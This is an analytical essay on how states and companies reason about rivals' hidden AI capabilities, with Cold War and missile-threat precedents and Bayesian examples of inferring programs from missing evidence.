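# Worst-case assumptions about rivals' hidden AI capabilities and the race they can drive

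## Rival AI programs and what can be hidden about them

States and companies that compete in artificial intelligence (AI) see only part of what their rivals have built, so they estimate the rest and act on that estimate. A government may tighten a trade restriction or fund a crash program, and a company may train its next model sooner and test it for less time. The rival sees the action, usually without seeing the estimate behind it, and responds, often by building faster and disclosing less. When the estimate is a worst-case assumption, the state or company plans as if its rival has the most dangerous capability that the evidence does not rule out.

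A rival's hidden capabilities are those it has, or has the means to build, but has not shown. A laboratory has a hidden capability if it has finished a model without announcing it, or if it has enough undeclared chips to train one within months. AI is unusually hard for outsiders to detect because a finished model is a computer file, which can run on a server for months without anyone outside the building noticing. A new missile, by contrast, has to fly before its owner can trust it, and other countries can watch the test.

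### Who competes, and where the public race stands

The competitors are mainly American and Chinese companies, together with the two governments that regulate them and worry about each other. The contest centers on frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American companies at the frontier (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) against dozens of Chinese developers, and argues that having so many developers makes surprise more likely. One of Gul's examples is Meituan, a food-delivery company. In June 2026 it released LongCat 2.0, a model trained entirely on Chinese chips, and by the end of the month the model had reached the top three on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Such a surprise need not involve much secrecy, because outsiders who watch a few famous laboratories can easily miss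 a company like Meituan.

American companies lead on public tests. The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into one Intelligence Index. In mid-November, its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The best open-weight model in late October was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained numerical parameters so that outsiders can run and examine the models, and Moonshot had promised to do so by November 4. On October 23, Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reported a score of 55 for Kimi and 58 for the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. Four days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a new version of the index that gave most of its weight to private questions or withheld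 answers. Opus stayed at 58 and Kimi dropped to 46, so the gap grew from three points to twelve for the same two models. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, gives the United States a lead of six to nine months and roughly seven times China's compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models, which analysts usually measure in chips or arithmetic operations.

Much of that difference in compute comes from export controls, mainly US limits on selling advanced AI chips to China. A second dispute is over distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. According to DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI accuse Chinese laboratories of bombarding their models with queries for this purpose, and the White House has described the practice as "industrial scale", while Beijing calls the accusations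 baseless. How much a Chinese model owes to distillation affects how much hidden strength an observer will infer. If Kimi K3, the model that Moonshot unveiled in July, owed its scores mostly to distillation, those scores overstate what Moonshot could do alone. Giulia Neaher, an analyst at the Stimson Center in Washington, told DW that much of the model's success came from talent, infrastructure and resources, and if she is right, Moonshot has more in reserve.

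Chinese officials worry about American models too. In September, China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, named Claude and GPT as examples of systems that make it easier to find software weaknesses and turn them into weapons, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

Once a developer releases a model, outsiders can measure some of what they previously had to guess. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in mid-July. By July 23, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government bodies, had tested its ability to attack computer systems and published the results in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for top American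 models. Such tests establish only the minimum a developer can do, because it may have stronger models it hasn't released, and worst-case assumptions concern those.

### Four things a rival can hide

A rival can hide chips and data centers, methods, unreleased trained models, and military or intelligence uses. Of these, only chips and data centers leave large physical traces by their nature.

Satellites, utilities and equipment suppliers can all detect a data center big enough to train a frontier model, because it needs a large building, cooling equipment and a lot of power. The chips inside are harder to track because they are small and easy to resell. According to Freedom Frequency, Chinese laboratories are scrambling to rent or smuggle the chips they need despite prohibitions from Washington and from Beijing, which wants them to buy Chinese chips. When a laboratory rents chips, an observer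 may find the data center, perhaps in a third country, and still not know whose model is training there. Claims about hidden Chinese chips have circulated since the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025.

Methods are the algorithms, data and training recipes that determine how much a laboratory gets out of its compute. They leave no physical trace, which limits what a chip count can prove. A method that halves the compute needed for a given result has the same effect as doubling the number of chips. Taken literally, Wang's ratio of seven to one would be offset if Chinese methods were seven times as efficient as American ones. Such a large advantage would be hard to hide because researchers and papers move between the two countries, but a chip count alone could not rule it out. Outsiders usually learn of a new method when somebody publishes it, an employee changes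 jobs, or a model turns out to be better than its known compute would suggest.

Trained but unreleased models are the clearest recent examples of hidden capabilities, and the best documented are American. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presented a broad range of new mathematical results from an "internal frontier model" that the public could not use. Outsiders learned of the model's ability only when OpenAI chose to publish those results. Earlier that year, Anthropic's staff had begun using an early version of a model called Claude Mythos Preview on February 24. In April Anthropic described the model in a system card, a developer's account of a model's abilities and safety tests, and announced that it would not make the model generally available because its capabilities had grown so much. The public got a model of the same class on June 9, about three and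 a half months after internal use began.

Even that release was partial. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the public Claude Fable 5 and the restricted Claude Mythos 5 were the same underlying model, but Fable passed queries on some sensitive topics to a weaker model. A foreign analyst who tested Fable's hacking skills might therefore have measured the safeguards and the weaker model. The arrangement continues with the current versions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable as available to all users and Mythos as available to organizations that apply for access and use it for cybersecurity or biomedical research.

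*Internal deployment* often means use by the developer alone. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) instead reserves the term for models that do privileged work within a laboratory, such as AI research or the generation of training data, and calls models that nobody outside can use *unreleased*. The distinction matters to a rival because an internal model that does research can speed up the development of its successor. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out that some systems may stay inside their developer for their whole lifetime.

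It is unclear whether companies will hide more of their best models in future. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with researchers on this question. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected laboratories to keep models capable of AI research internal, and 20% expected public release. One participant thought that a company would train a large model, withhold it, and sell cheaper models distilled from it, partly so that competitors could not distill the original. Others said that the need for revenue, insiders who leak milestones, and a culture of boasting work against secrecy. Twenty answers are too few to settle the question, but they show that people in the field take the possibility of a lasting gap between public and private models seriously.

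Governments may not know what their own companies have, either. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a circular problem in which regulators cannot independently determine what internal systems exist or what they can do, and would need oversight to get the information that oversight requires. A foreign government has even less legal access, though its spies may supply some information. A company may also be unaware for a time of what its own system can do. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on governing internal deployment, finds it unclear whether developers assess internal systems as they assess public ones, and warns that they may discover a system's capabilities only by using it.

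Military and intelligence uses differ from the rest because the purpose may be the only special thing a state has to hide. The same chips can run a model for a bank or a cyber command, and the two jobs look alike from outside the building. Contracts, weapons that carry the software, and the attacks themselves can reveal a use. Without such evidence, an observer has to infer from the commercial product what a state might do with it, which is close to what Chen did with Claude and GPT.

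Outsiders can see the buildings and power lines of a rival's AI program but little else, so their estimates tend to start from compute. Most of the uncertainty is in inferring capability from that compute.

### False alarms and missed threats

Someone estimating a rival's hidden capability can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is concluding that a dangerous capability exists when it does not. A missed threat is failing to recognize one that does exist.

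With a given body of evidence, reducing missed programs tends to increase false alarms, and vice versa, because the same ambiguous signs appear in both harmless and dangerous cases. Suppose an intelligence office watches 100 foreign laboratories, ten of which have a secret frontier program. If it requires strong signs before raising an alarm, it might catch five of the ten and wrongly accuse nine of the other 90. To miss fewer programs, it could also count weaker signs, such as an unexplained power contract or a researcher who has stopped publishing. It might then catch nine of the ten, but false alarms might rise from nine to 45 because many innocent laboratories show the same signs. Reducing both errors at once requires better evidence that more clearly distinguishes the two groups.

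How weak a sign should suffice depends on what each error costs. Let *p* be the probability that the hidden capability exists, *M* the cost of a missed threat and *F* the cost of a false alarm. Preparing for the capability wastes *F* with probability 1 − *p*, and failing to prepare loses *M* with probability *p*. On average, then, preparation is the cheaper course when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which is to say when

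*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a missed threat would do nine times as much harm as a false alarm, preparing is justified once the probability of the threat exceeds 10%. A sensible planner may therefore prepare for a threat that probably does not exist.

*F* is the weak point of this sum because it is easy to count only the money and leave out the rival's reaction. In a security dilemma, steps that one side takes for its own safety make the other less safe. Washington can regard chip controls as protection, for example, while Beijing sees a threat to its industry and pushes its laboratories toward domestic chips. The technology specialist Alvin Graylin told DW that the controls had also forced Chinese developers to be "more creative and efficient". If an alarm was false when a government raised it, reactions like these can make it less false afterwards, a process that theorists of international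 politics call the spiral model. *F* should include the harm from that change and the chance that a hurried developer cuts its safety tests.

### A worst case and a high estimate

Someone who makes a worst-case assumption considers only whether the evidence rules the danger out. The planner who acts on a 10% chance of danger is cautious but has not made that assumption, because the same planner would not act on a 2% chance.

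A worst-case assumption also differs from a high best estimate, although the two can produce identical plans. Suppose an analyst thinks that a rival laboratory most likely has 100,000 advanced chips, but can rule out only numbers above 300,000. If this analyst plans for the worst case, the plan assumes 300,000. A second analyst has seen shipping records and believes that the true number is 300,000, so prepares for the same rival. Inspectors then visit the laboratory's main data center and count 100,000 chips. The second analyst now has reason to lower the estimate sharply, while the worst-case planner still wants to know whether there could be another data center.

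Losing information also widens the gap between the best estimate and the worst case. If the rival stops reporting its purchases, and the first analyst can now rule out only numbers above 600,000, the worst case has doubled, while the best estimate may not change. A worst-case assumption therefore tends to grow as analysts know less, even when the rival has bought nothing.

In public argument, worst-case planning assumptions are often presented as facts. An official may be right to plan for a rival having 300,000 chips as a precaution, but telling a legislature that the rival has that many is a form of threat inflation, which means describing a danger as larger or more certain than the evidence supports.

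## Judging rivals by what they could do, not by what they intend

Long before AI, military planners handled uncertainty about rivals with capabilities-based planning, in which they prepare for what a rival could do, whatever they think it intends. The argument is that a government can change its intentions in an afternoon, after a coup or a border clash, and can lie about them until then, while a fleet or a missile force takes years to build. A country that waits for clear signs of hostility before it arms may find that its rival's forces are ready and its own are ten years away.

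The Pentagon adopted the approach by name in its 2001 defense review. Planners were to ask how an adversary might fight, rather than which country it would be or where the war would start, and to build forces flexible enough to meet several kinds of threat. Intelligence agencies apply the same idea to particular countries. The National Intelligence Council's *Foreign Missile Developments and the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States* (1999) forecast missile programs up to 2015 largely from technical capability. It assumed that those countries' intentions would not change much, because US intelligence agencies considered political forecasts over such a period nearly impossible. The agencies noted that fifteen years earlier the Soviet Union had been a rival superpower and Iraq had shared interests with the United States.

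### The realist argument

Realists, who explain world politics mainly by the distribution of power among states, see this practical difficulty as a general one. In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), John Mearsheimer argued that no state can be certain what another intends. In his view, every great power has some capacity to attack, and no higher authority will rescue the victim, so a state that wants to survive has to fear the others and gather as much power as it can.

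In the Belfer Center's *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (2015), the political scientist Sebastian Rosato defends the premise that states cannot be sure of a rival's intentions. He defines intentions as a state's plans for threatening or using force. Only a handful of people hold such plans, and they can keep them secret even in a democracy. Indirect evidence is not much more reliable. A state that wants only security may still plan to get it by destroying a rival. States rarely disarm far enough to prove that their intentions are peaceful, their arsenals mix offensive and defensive weapons, and powerful members of a treaty can break it. Past behavior is a guide only while the same leader, with the same goals, faces the same circumstances. Even someone who knew a rival's present plans could not know its future ones, because new leaders take office and old ones change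 their minds.

This is a persuasive argument against certainty, but it doesn't establish that a state should assume hostility. A government that cannot be sure a rival is peaceful may still have good grounds for thinking it 90% likely. Rosato's chapter *Against Optimism* sets out to rebut the other side's arguments, including the argument that several weak clues can together make a dependable one. The Asan Forum's *Deciphering China's Intentions* takes roughly that view of China. Party documents, the resources that China builds up and its record in regional disputes are each imperfect evidence, but they give some insight into Beijing's ambitions, both alone and in combination.

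### From what a rival has to what nobody can rule out

Capabilities-based planning need not involve a worst-case assumption. It turns into one by steps, and at each step the planner asks for less evidence.

A cautious planner begins with what the rival has. A missile counts only if there is evidence for it, such as photographs of launchers or a flight test tracked by radar. The planner then considers what the rival could have. Here the evidence is factories, engineers and imported engines, and an analyst has to guess how quickly a government could turn them into weapons. On this evidence, a government that has decided against the weapon can look the same as one that is halfway to building it. American fears of a "missile gap" in the late 1950s grew partly out of estimates of what the Soviet Union could build.

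Finally, the planner includes whatever nobody can rule out, even without evidence for it, because a well-hidden program would also leave analysts with nothing to see. Team B, a panel of outside experts, made this argument about Soviet weapons in 1976. The burden of proof then falls on the rival, which would have to show that it has no program anywhere.

Judging rivals by what they could do makes the list of threats longer. In 1993, US agencies judged that only China and the former Soviet states could hit the continental United States with land-based missiles. Two years later they estimated that India, Israel and Japan could build intercontinental missiles in as few as five years if they wanted to. If planners also count every state that might buy a complete missile, or fire a short-range one from a ship, the list has no obvious end.

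### The Rumsfeld Commission

American planners went through all of these steps in a dispute in the 1990s. *Assessing the Assessment* (Cirincione, 2000) quotes the official estimates that began it. In 1993 the intelligence agencies thought it unlikely that any new country would be able to strike the continental United States with a land-based missile within 15 years. In 1995 they again expected no country other than the major declared nuclear powers to pose such a threat to Canada or the 48 contiguous states. Republicans in Congress accused the agencies of shaping the 1995 estimate to suit the Clinton administration, but a panel of experts found its methods and conclusions reasonable, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Panel endorses US National Intelligence Council assessment of missile threat* (1996).

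Congress then created another panel, with nine members, under Donald Rumsfeld, who had been defense secretary in the 1970s and would be again in 2001. In *Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States* (1998), the Rumsfeld Commission framed its work around three questions: what was known about each country's missile program, what was not known, and whether a power intent on threatening the United States could buy or steal the technology it needed and arrange its program to give Washington as little warning as possible. The third question is about what is possible, and the answer is nearly always yes for a state with money and some engineers.

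The commissioners wrote openly that their method required analysts to extrapolate "beyond what the hard evidence at hand unequivocally supports". They had good reasons for it. When analysts had kept to what they knew, their assessments had lagged two to eight years behind the real programs and had missed some significant programs entirely. North Korea, for example, had deployed the No Dong, a missile with a range of 1,300 km, after what seems to have been a single successful test. American analysts had been waiting for the long series of tests that the United States or Russia would have run.

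The commission concluded that North Korea and Iran would be able to inflict major destruction on the United States within about five years of deciding to acquire the means, and Iraq within ten. Washington might not know about the decision for several of those years. The forecast is hard to test because it counts from a date that may be secret. If five years pass without a missile, a defender of the forecast can say that the decision came later.

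In *The Rumsfeld Commission Corrects Faulty Assessment*, Spring (1998) welcomed the commission's findings on behalf of the conservative Heritage Foundation, but General Hugh Shelton, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, was deeply skeptical of nearly every key point, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Missile Controversies*. Then, on August 31, 1998, North Korea launched a three-stage rocket, the Taepo Dong-1. It failed to put its small satellite into orbit, but US agencies had not known that it had a third stage, the sort of surprise the commission had warned about.

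The agencies loosened their standards in the 1999 estimate in three ways, according to Cirincione. They gave more prominence than earlier estimates had to what countries could do, alongside what countries were likely to do. They counted a threat to any part of the 50 states, which brought in missiles with about 5,000 km less range because the western Aleutian Islands are that far from Seattle. They also dated a threat from a missile's first flight test instead of its deployment, which made it appear about five years earlier. Cirincione thinks these changes account for almost all of the difference from the earlier estimates, so a reader could mistake the new standards for a leap in foreign technology.

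The agencies defended the change of date by arguing that a new missile power might treat a weapon as usable after one successful flight, and they cited the No Dong as a precedent. Cirincione countered with India's Agni missile, which had flown in 1994 and, in a longer-range version, in 1999, but had still not entered production. According to a parenthesis in the estimate, some of the agencies' own analysts also thought the emphasis on what countries "could" develop gave too much credence to implausible developments.

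### What North Korea and Iran had built

In *Rumsfeld Reprise* (2003), Thielmann, a former State Department intelligence official, compared the commission's warning with what had happened in the five years since it finished. Neither North Korea nor Iran had flight-tested a missile with even half the range of an intercontinental one (usually defined as more than 5,500 km). Thielmann accepted that the commission's five-year estimate formally started from a country's decision to build such a missile. But the commissioners had written that both countries were "even now" pursuing missiles to threaten US territory, and most readers would have assumed that the five years had already begun.

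North Korea's delay was partly political. It suspended long-range tests in September 1999 as relations with Washington improved, and ended the moratorium only in March 2005, according to the South China Morning Post's *Key dates in North Korea's missile development*. The agencies had deliberately left such political changes out of their forecast. Engineering problems also held the program back. The larger Taepo Dong-2 exploded 40 seconds into its first flight, in July 2006. North Korea first successfully tested an intercontinental missile on July 4, 2017 (Davenport 2017, *North Korea's ICBM Presents 'Global Threat'*), 19 years after the report and 14 years after the date most readers would have taken from it.

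The commission was right that the missile would arrive, as its defenders can point out. After a leaked assessment that North Korea could fit a nuclear weapon to a long-range missile, the Lexington Institute's *Intelligence Leak Confirms Missile Threat Commission's Predictions* said the commission's findings had aged remarkably well. But anyone deciding in 1999 how much to spend on missile defense would have needed a different program for a threat due in 2003 than for one due in 2017.

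Iran had still not tested an intercontinental missile by early 2026. In 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency thought that Iran could have one by 2035 if it chose to. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association told PolitiFact that American agencies had been saying since the mid-1990s that such a missile was about ten years away (Sherman 2026). President Trump nevertheless told Congress in February 2026 that Iranian missiles would "soon" reach the United States. Reuters reported that US intelligence did not support the claim (Landay, Pamuk and Slattery 2026).

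About three weeks later, on March 20, during the war that followed, Iran fired missiles at the joint British and American base on Diego Garcia, about 4,000 km away. *Iran launches missiles at U.K.-U.S. base 2,500 miles away* (Magdy and Mednick, 2026) reported that the attack failed but suggested that Iran's missiles could fly farther than Tehran had acknowledged. Two weeks earlier, according to Janes, Iran's foreign minister had repeated that the country deliberately kept its missiles' range below 2,000 km. Planners who relied on that statement would have left the base exposed. Iran did have a hidden capability, with about twice the range it admitted to, but it was still well short of the intercontinental missile in Trump's speech.

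### The one percent doctrine

In November 2001, Vice President Dick Cheney attended a briefing about Pakistani scientists who might have been helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon. If there was a 1% chance that they were, Cheney said, "we have to treat it as a certainty, in terms of our response". The journalist Ron Suskind described the meeting in his book *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) and read the passage aloud in a PBS interview of the same name. According to The American Prospect's *Doctrinal Errors*, Cheney's rule separated analysis from action and made mere suspicion the standard.

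Acting on a 1% chance can be sensible when the danger is a nuclear bomb in a city and the response is to question some scientists. The doctrine is extreme because it treats that chance as a "certainty". The analysts' estimate then no longer affects the decision, and a 1% threat calls for the same response as an 80% one. Suppose a government faces 50 unrelated threats, each with a 1% chance of being real. The chance that at least one is real is about 39%, so modest precautions against all 50 may be wise. But a government that treated each as certain would mount 50 full responses, even though the expected number of real threats is only 0.5.

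No government could treat every 1% threat as a certainty, and Washington Monthly's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) noted that the Bush administration had not done so. It had to choose which threats to act on. Because the doctrine ignores differences in probability, it offers little help with that choice, and officials may choose whichever threat they find most vivid or already believed in.

### Can planners leave intentions out?

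Critics of capabilities-based planning doubt that anyone plans from capability alone. Britain and France have nuclear missiles that can reach American cities, and no one in Washington prepares for an attack by them. In 1995, US agencies set aside India, Israel and Japan because they thought those countries unlikely to make the investment. The Rumsfeld Commission likewise chose to study countries that gave it "particular reason to be concerned", and assumed hostile intent when it asked about determined powers. A planner can fairly reply that separating friends from possible enemies takes much less knowledge than predicting an attack, but a planner who says this concedes that some judgments about intentions are reliable enough to plan on.

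Money spent on one possible threat is also unavailable for others. Thielmann argued that the commission's report drew funds away from defenses against the shorter-range missiles that already threatened American troops and toward defenses against intercontinental ones. The 1999 estimate noted that an attacker could deliver a chemical or biological weapon by other means, some of them more reliable than a barely tested missile. In the commission's defense, its members disagreed about how to respond to the threat, and their unanimous recommendation was a review of any policy that depended on long warning, a step that costs very little.

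In practice, leaders also judge intentions, whatever theorists advise. Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) drew on 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to study how British officials judged Nazi Germany before the Second World War, and how the Carter and Reagan administrations judged the Soviet Union. It compared three explanations: observers infer intentions from a rival's military capabilities, they infer them from its behavior, or they attend selectively to evidence that suits their own expectations and their organization's habits. The records strongly supported selective attention and gave the other two only mixed support. Yarhi-Milo found that policymakers sometimes ignored costly signals, which are actions a state would be unlikely to take if it were bluffing, and that they paid more attention to vivid information. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A*,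 personal meetings mattered a great deal to leaders, while intelligence analysts concentrated on factors such as military capability.

A realist can answer that leaders who judge intentions often get them wrong. Neville Chamberlain came home from meeting Adolf Hitler in September 1938 believing that Hitler would keep his word. But Ronald Reagan came to trust Mikhail Gorbachev over several summits, and was largely right. Yarhi-Milo's findings suggest that a rule against judging intentions won't stop leaders from doing so, and may only keep them from doing it carefully. The Jerusalem Institute for Strategy and Security (JISS) proposes a compromise for Israeli intelligence. Analysts would base each judgment on observable commitments and state in advance what evidence would change their minds. A pure worst-case assumption can't meet the second requirement, because a search that finds nothing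 is never counted as evidence against it.

### When the capability is software

Capabilities-based planning made sense for fleets and missiles because they change more slowly than intentions do, but AI software often doesn't. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up about a terabyte, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in under 15 minutes. Once a developer releases an open-weight model, any government with enough chips can run it, and adapting it to a military task may take only weeks. A state without a military AI program could therefore acquire one in less time than a new government needs to settle in.

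Once an AI model is finished, a rival could go from being able to acquire a capability to having it within weeks, whereas with missiles this took years. The shorter gap makes it more reasonable to plan for what a rival could have. The Rumsfeld Commission worried about warning times of less than five years, but a laboratory that copies a model onto a military server may give no warning.

Capability is also weaker evidence of danger than it used to be. An intercontinental missile has few uses besides attack, whereas most uses of an AI model are civilian. If dozens of countries can run such a model, a planner who looks only at capability has to treat all of them as threats. To narrow the list, the planner needs evidence of how each country uses the model, which is evidence about its intentions.

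Hardware still changes slowly. A copied model needs chips to run, so the number of copies a state can use at once depends on data centers that take a year or more to build. Training a more capable successor also requires chips. The old argument from long construction times therefore holds up fairly well for compute.

Speed can help the defender too. A government that wanted protection from missiles in 2010 had to start work in the 1990s, on poor evidence, because interceptors and radars take so long to develop. A defender that can repair vulnerable software within days of learning about an attack method can wait for better evidence, unless the first attack would do most of the damage or the repairs have to reach power stations and hospitals that update their systems once a year.

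## Drawing conclusions from missing evidence

When a search for a rival's program finds nothing, a planner who counts unseen threats has to consider that the rival may have no program or may have hidden one well. Which explanation the result favors depends on how often a search would miss a real program, compared with how often it would find nothing if there were no program.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, combines the two. Start with the probability of each possibility before the search, called the prior. Multiply it by how likely that possibility made the result. The revised chance of a program is its share of the total:

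P(program | nothing found) = P(nothing found | program) × P(program) / [P(nothing found | program) × P(program) + P(nothing found | no program) × P(no program)]

The vertical bar means "given".

Suppose an agency puts the chance that a rival has a secret AI program at 20%. If there is no program, the agency would find no sign of one 95% of the time, and something harmless would look suspicious the other 5%. If there is a program, the agency would miss it 60% of the time. Out of 100 such rivals, 20 would have a program, and the agency would miss 12 of those. It would also find nothing in 76 of the 80 without one. Finding nothing therefore lowers the chance of a program from 20% to 12 in 88, or about 14%.

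A second agency believes that this rival's programs always stay hidden. All 20 cases with a program therefore show no trace, and they make up 20 of the 96 cases without a trace, or about 21%. For this agency, the same empty search slightly raises the chance that a program exists.

The gap widens with more searching. After five independent searches find nothing, the first agency's estimate has fallen to about 2% and the second's has risen to 24%. Both started with the same prior and saw the same evidence, so the gap comes only from their different assumptions about how well the rival hides.

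Taken literally, the second agency's assumption that real programs never leave a trace implies that a suspicious trace proves there is no program. Hardly any analyst would accept that, and most who talk about perfect concealment would treat a suspicious power contract as confirmation of a program. But an analyst who counts both a trace and its absence as signs of a program is no longer basing the conclusion on the evidence.

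An agency can roughly estimate how often rivals hide programs successfully by checking its own records for the share of now-known programs that it missed at the time. The estimate will be too low if some programs never came to light. It is still better than an estimate chosen after the search, when an analyst who already believes the program exists can always explain the failure to find it by assuming that the rival hides programs very well.

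### Team B

In 1976 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), then led by George H. W. Bush, let outsiders examine the secret evidence behind its yearly estimate of Soviet nuclear forces. Two panels studied air defense and missile accuracy, and a third, now known as Team B, studied Soviet aims. The third panel's declassified report, the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), lists Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, as the panel's leader. The other members were William Van Cleave, a professor who had taken part in arms talks with Moscow; the retired generals Daniel Graham and John Vogt; and Thomas Wolfe of the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The panel's five advisers included Paul Nitze, a former deputy secretary of defense, and Paul Wolfowitz, then a young official at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency.

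Team B acknowledged in its introduction that the selection of its members had deliberately favored people with a "more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies held, and that twelve weeks had not been enough time. A panel chosen this way would probably have reached an alarming conclusion whether or not the evidence supported one, so its conclusion alone was very weak evidence of the threat. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* endorsed the idea of outside review and found some of the panel's criticisms valid, but objected that the panel represented only one segment of opinion.

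The panel reasoned from missing evidence most clearly in its treatment of submarines. American missile submarines could survive a Soviet first strike as long as the Soviet navy couldn't find them. Navies usually find submarines by sound, and Soviet acoustic technology lagged, but the Soviets were also studying other methods, such as detecting a submarine's magnetism or wake. In 1975 the agencies judged that the Soviet Union had little chance of detecting and tracking the submarines in the open ocean within ten years.

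Team B replied that the Soviet Union had made a major commitment to this research in the mid-1960s. It wrote that, given such an effort, "the absence of a deployed system by this time is difficult to understand". It suggested this could mean that the Soviet Union had already deployed some of these systems and would deploy more in the next few years.

A simpler explanation is that the problem was hard and the research had not yet worked. Suppose an analyst who knew about the spending estimated a 10% chance that a working system was in service. If the United States had a 50% chance of detecting such a system, finding nothing would lower the estimate to about 5%. If it had no chance of detecting one, the estimate would stay at 10%. No assumption about Soviet secrecy would raise the estimate, unless analysts would sometimes have reported a system that didn't exist. The spending was a reason for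 a higher starting estimate, but Team B in effect counted it again when it treated the lack of a visible system as a hint of a hidden one.

Team B made a better argument in the same passage. It pointed out that the agencies admitted to large gaps in their knowledge of Soviet research, yet made a very firm ten-year forecast. It asked for neutral scientists to review the Navy's closely held evidence, a sensible way to replace an assumption with information.

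Team B's forecasts of visible weapons are easier to check. It expected the Soviet Union to have built perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, and thought a factory's expansion might mean even more. The journalist Fareed Zakaria later put the actual number in 1984 at 235. Anne Hessing Cahn, who joined the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1977, said that most of Team B's specific allegations about weapons were wrong. Raymond Garthoff of the Brookings Institution concluded much the same from the declassified records, and added that Team B's mistaken corrections always made the danger look larger.

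Pipes (1986), in *Team B*, defended the panel mainly on the question of Soviet aims. Pipes argued that a knife means something different in the hands of a chef than in the hands of a gang leader, so analysts cannot interpret a weapon without some view of its owner. Pipes accused the CIA of "mirror-imaging", or assuming that Soviet leaders thought as Americans did and saw nuclear weapons only as a deterrent, even though Soviet military journals discussed how to win a nuclear war. There was also reason to suspect that official estimates ran low, since the CIA had recently raised its figure for Soviet defense spending from 6–8% of national output to 11–13%. As a member of Reagan's National Security Council staff, Pipes later read the estimates written after 1976 and judged them better in every respect. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) argues that some of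 the faults Team B identified still distort American assessments.

Richard Betts, a political scientist at Columbia University, thought that the two sides had confused how the Soviet Union planned to fight a nuclear war with whether its leaders wanted one. The war plans were clearly offensive, and almost nobody disputed that. But there was much more evidence that Soviet leaders would do almost anything to avoid a nuclear war than that they wanted one. Pipes was therefore right about something important, but this doesn't support the argument about submarines, because a government that plans to win a war can still fail to build a submarine detector.

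### Flyorov and the missing papers

A rival's silence is strong evidence of a secret when a rival with nothing to hide would have said something. Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist, had helped discover in 1940 that uranium atoms sometimes split without any outside trigger. During the war he noticed that American journals had stopped printing new papers on nuclear physics, and concluded that the United States had a secret project. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet one, according to a 1995 review of David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books.

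Flyorov was right that scientists were withholding their results, as the physicist Leo Szilard had been urging colleagues to do since 1939. *Участие в атомном проекте СССР* (Дьяков and Гуревич, 2013), a history of the institute where Flyorov worked, records that open publications on uranium disappeared from mid-1940. The most obvious innocent explanation was that American physicists were busy with other war work, as Soviet ones were. But in that case papers would have thinned out across physics, beginning around the time the United States entered the war in December 1941.

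The journals' silence was much stronger evidence of a secret project than an empty search is of a hidden weapon. Suppose, as rough figures, that the journals would fall silent 90% of the time if there were a secret project and 5% of the time if there were not. A prior probability of 20% then rises to about 82%. In the earlier example, even perfect concealment could raise it only to 21%, because a search of an innocent rival would nearly always find nothing too.

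Flyorov's discovery had also drawn no American response. According to a Soviet account quoted by JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's site, this helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were developing a bomb. The lack of response was weaker evidence, because scientists ignore many papers for ordinary reasons and the war in Europe had already disrupted contact between laboratories.

Flyorov could infer from the missing papers that a project existed, but not how far it had got. When he wrote to Stalin, no reactor had yet run anywhere, and the first American one started only that December. It is unclear whether Stalin saw the letter, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*. The Soviet government had more direct evidence, because by October 1941 its spies had obtained a report from the Maud Committee, a British scientific panel that judged an atomic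 bomb feasible. Even then, Stalin restarted nuclear research on a modest scale, and ordered a crash program only after the United States bombed Hiroshima in August 1945.

### When an AI laboratory goes quiet

Someone watching a foreign AI laboratory can ask what Flyorov's example suggests: how often would a laboratory without a secret program look like this?

The closest parallel today is an AI laboratory that stops publishing, but that is much weaker evidence of a secret program. Physicists in 1940 published routinely, while AI companies have commercial reasons not to. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it sold access to the model but withheld its size and training method. If companies are protecting trade secrets, many of them should publish less at the same time, mostly about commercially valuable methods, while their researchers stay visible and their products keep improving. A secret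 state program would be more likely to stop papers on one topic and take the people who work on it out of public view, while the same laboratory kept publishing on other topics. If 90% of laboratories with secret programs have cut back on papers, but so have 70% of those without, a cutback raises a 20% prior probability of a secret program to only about 24%.

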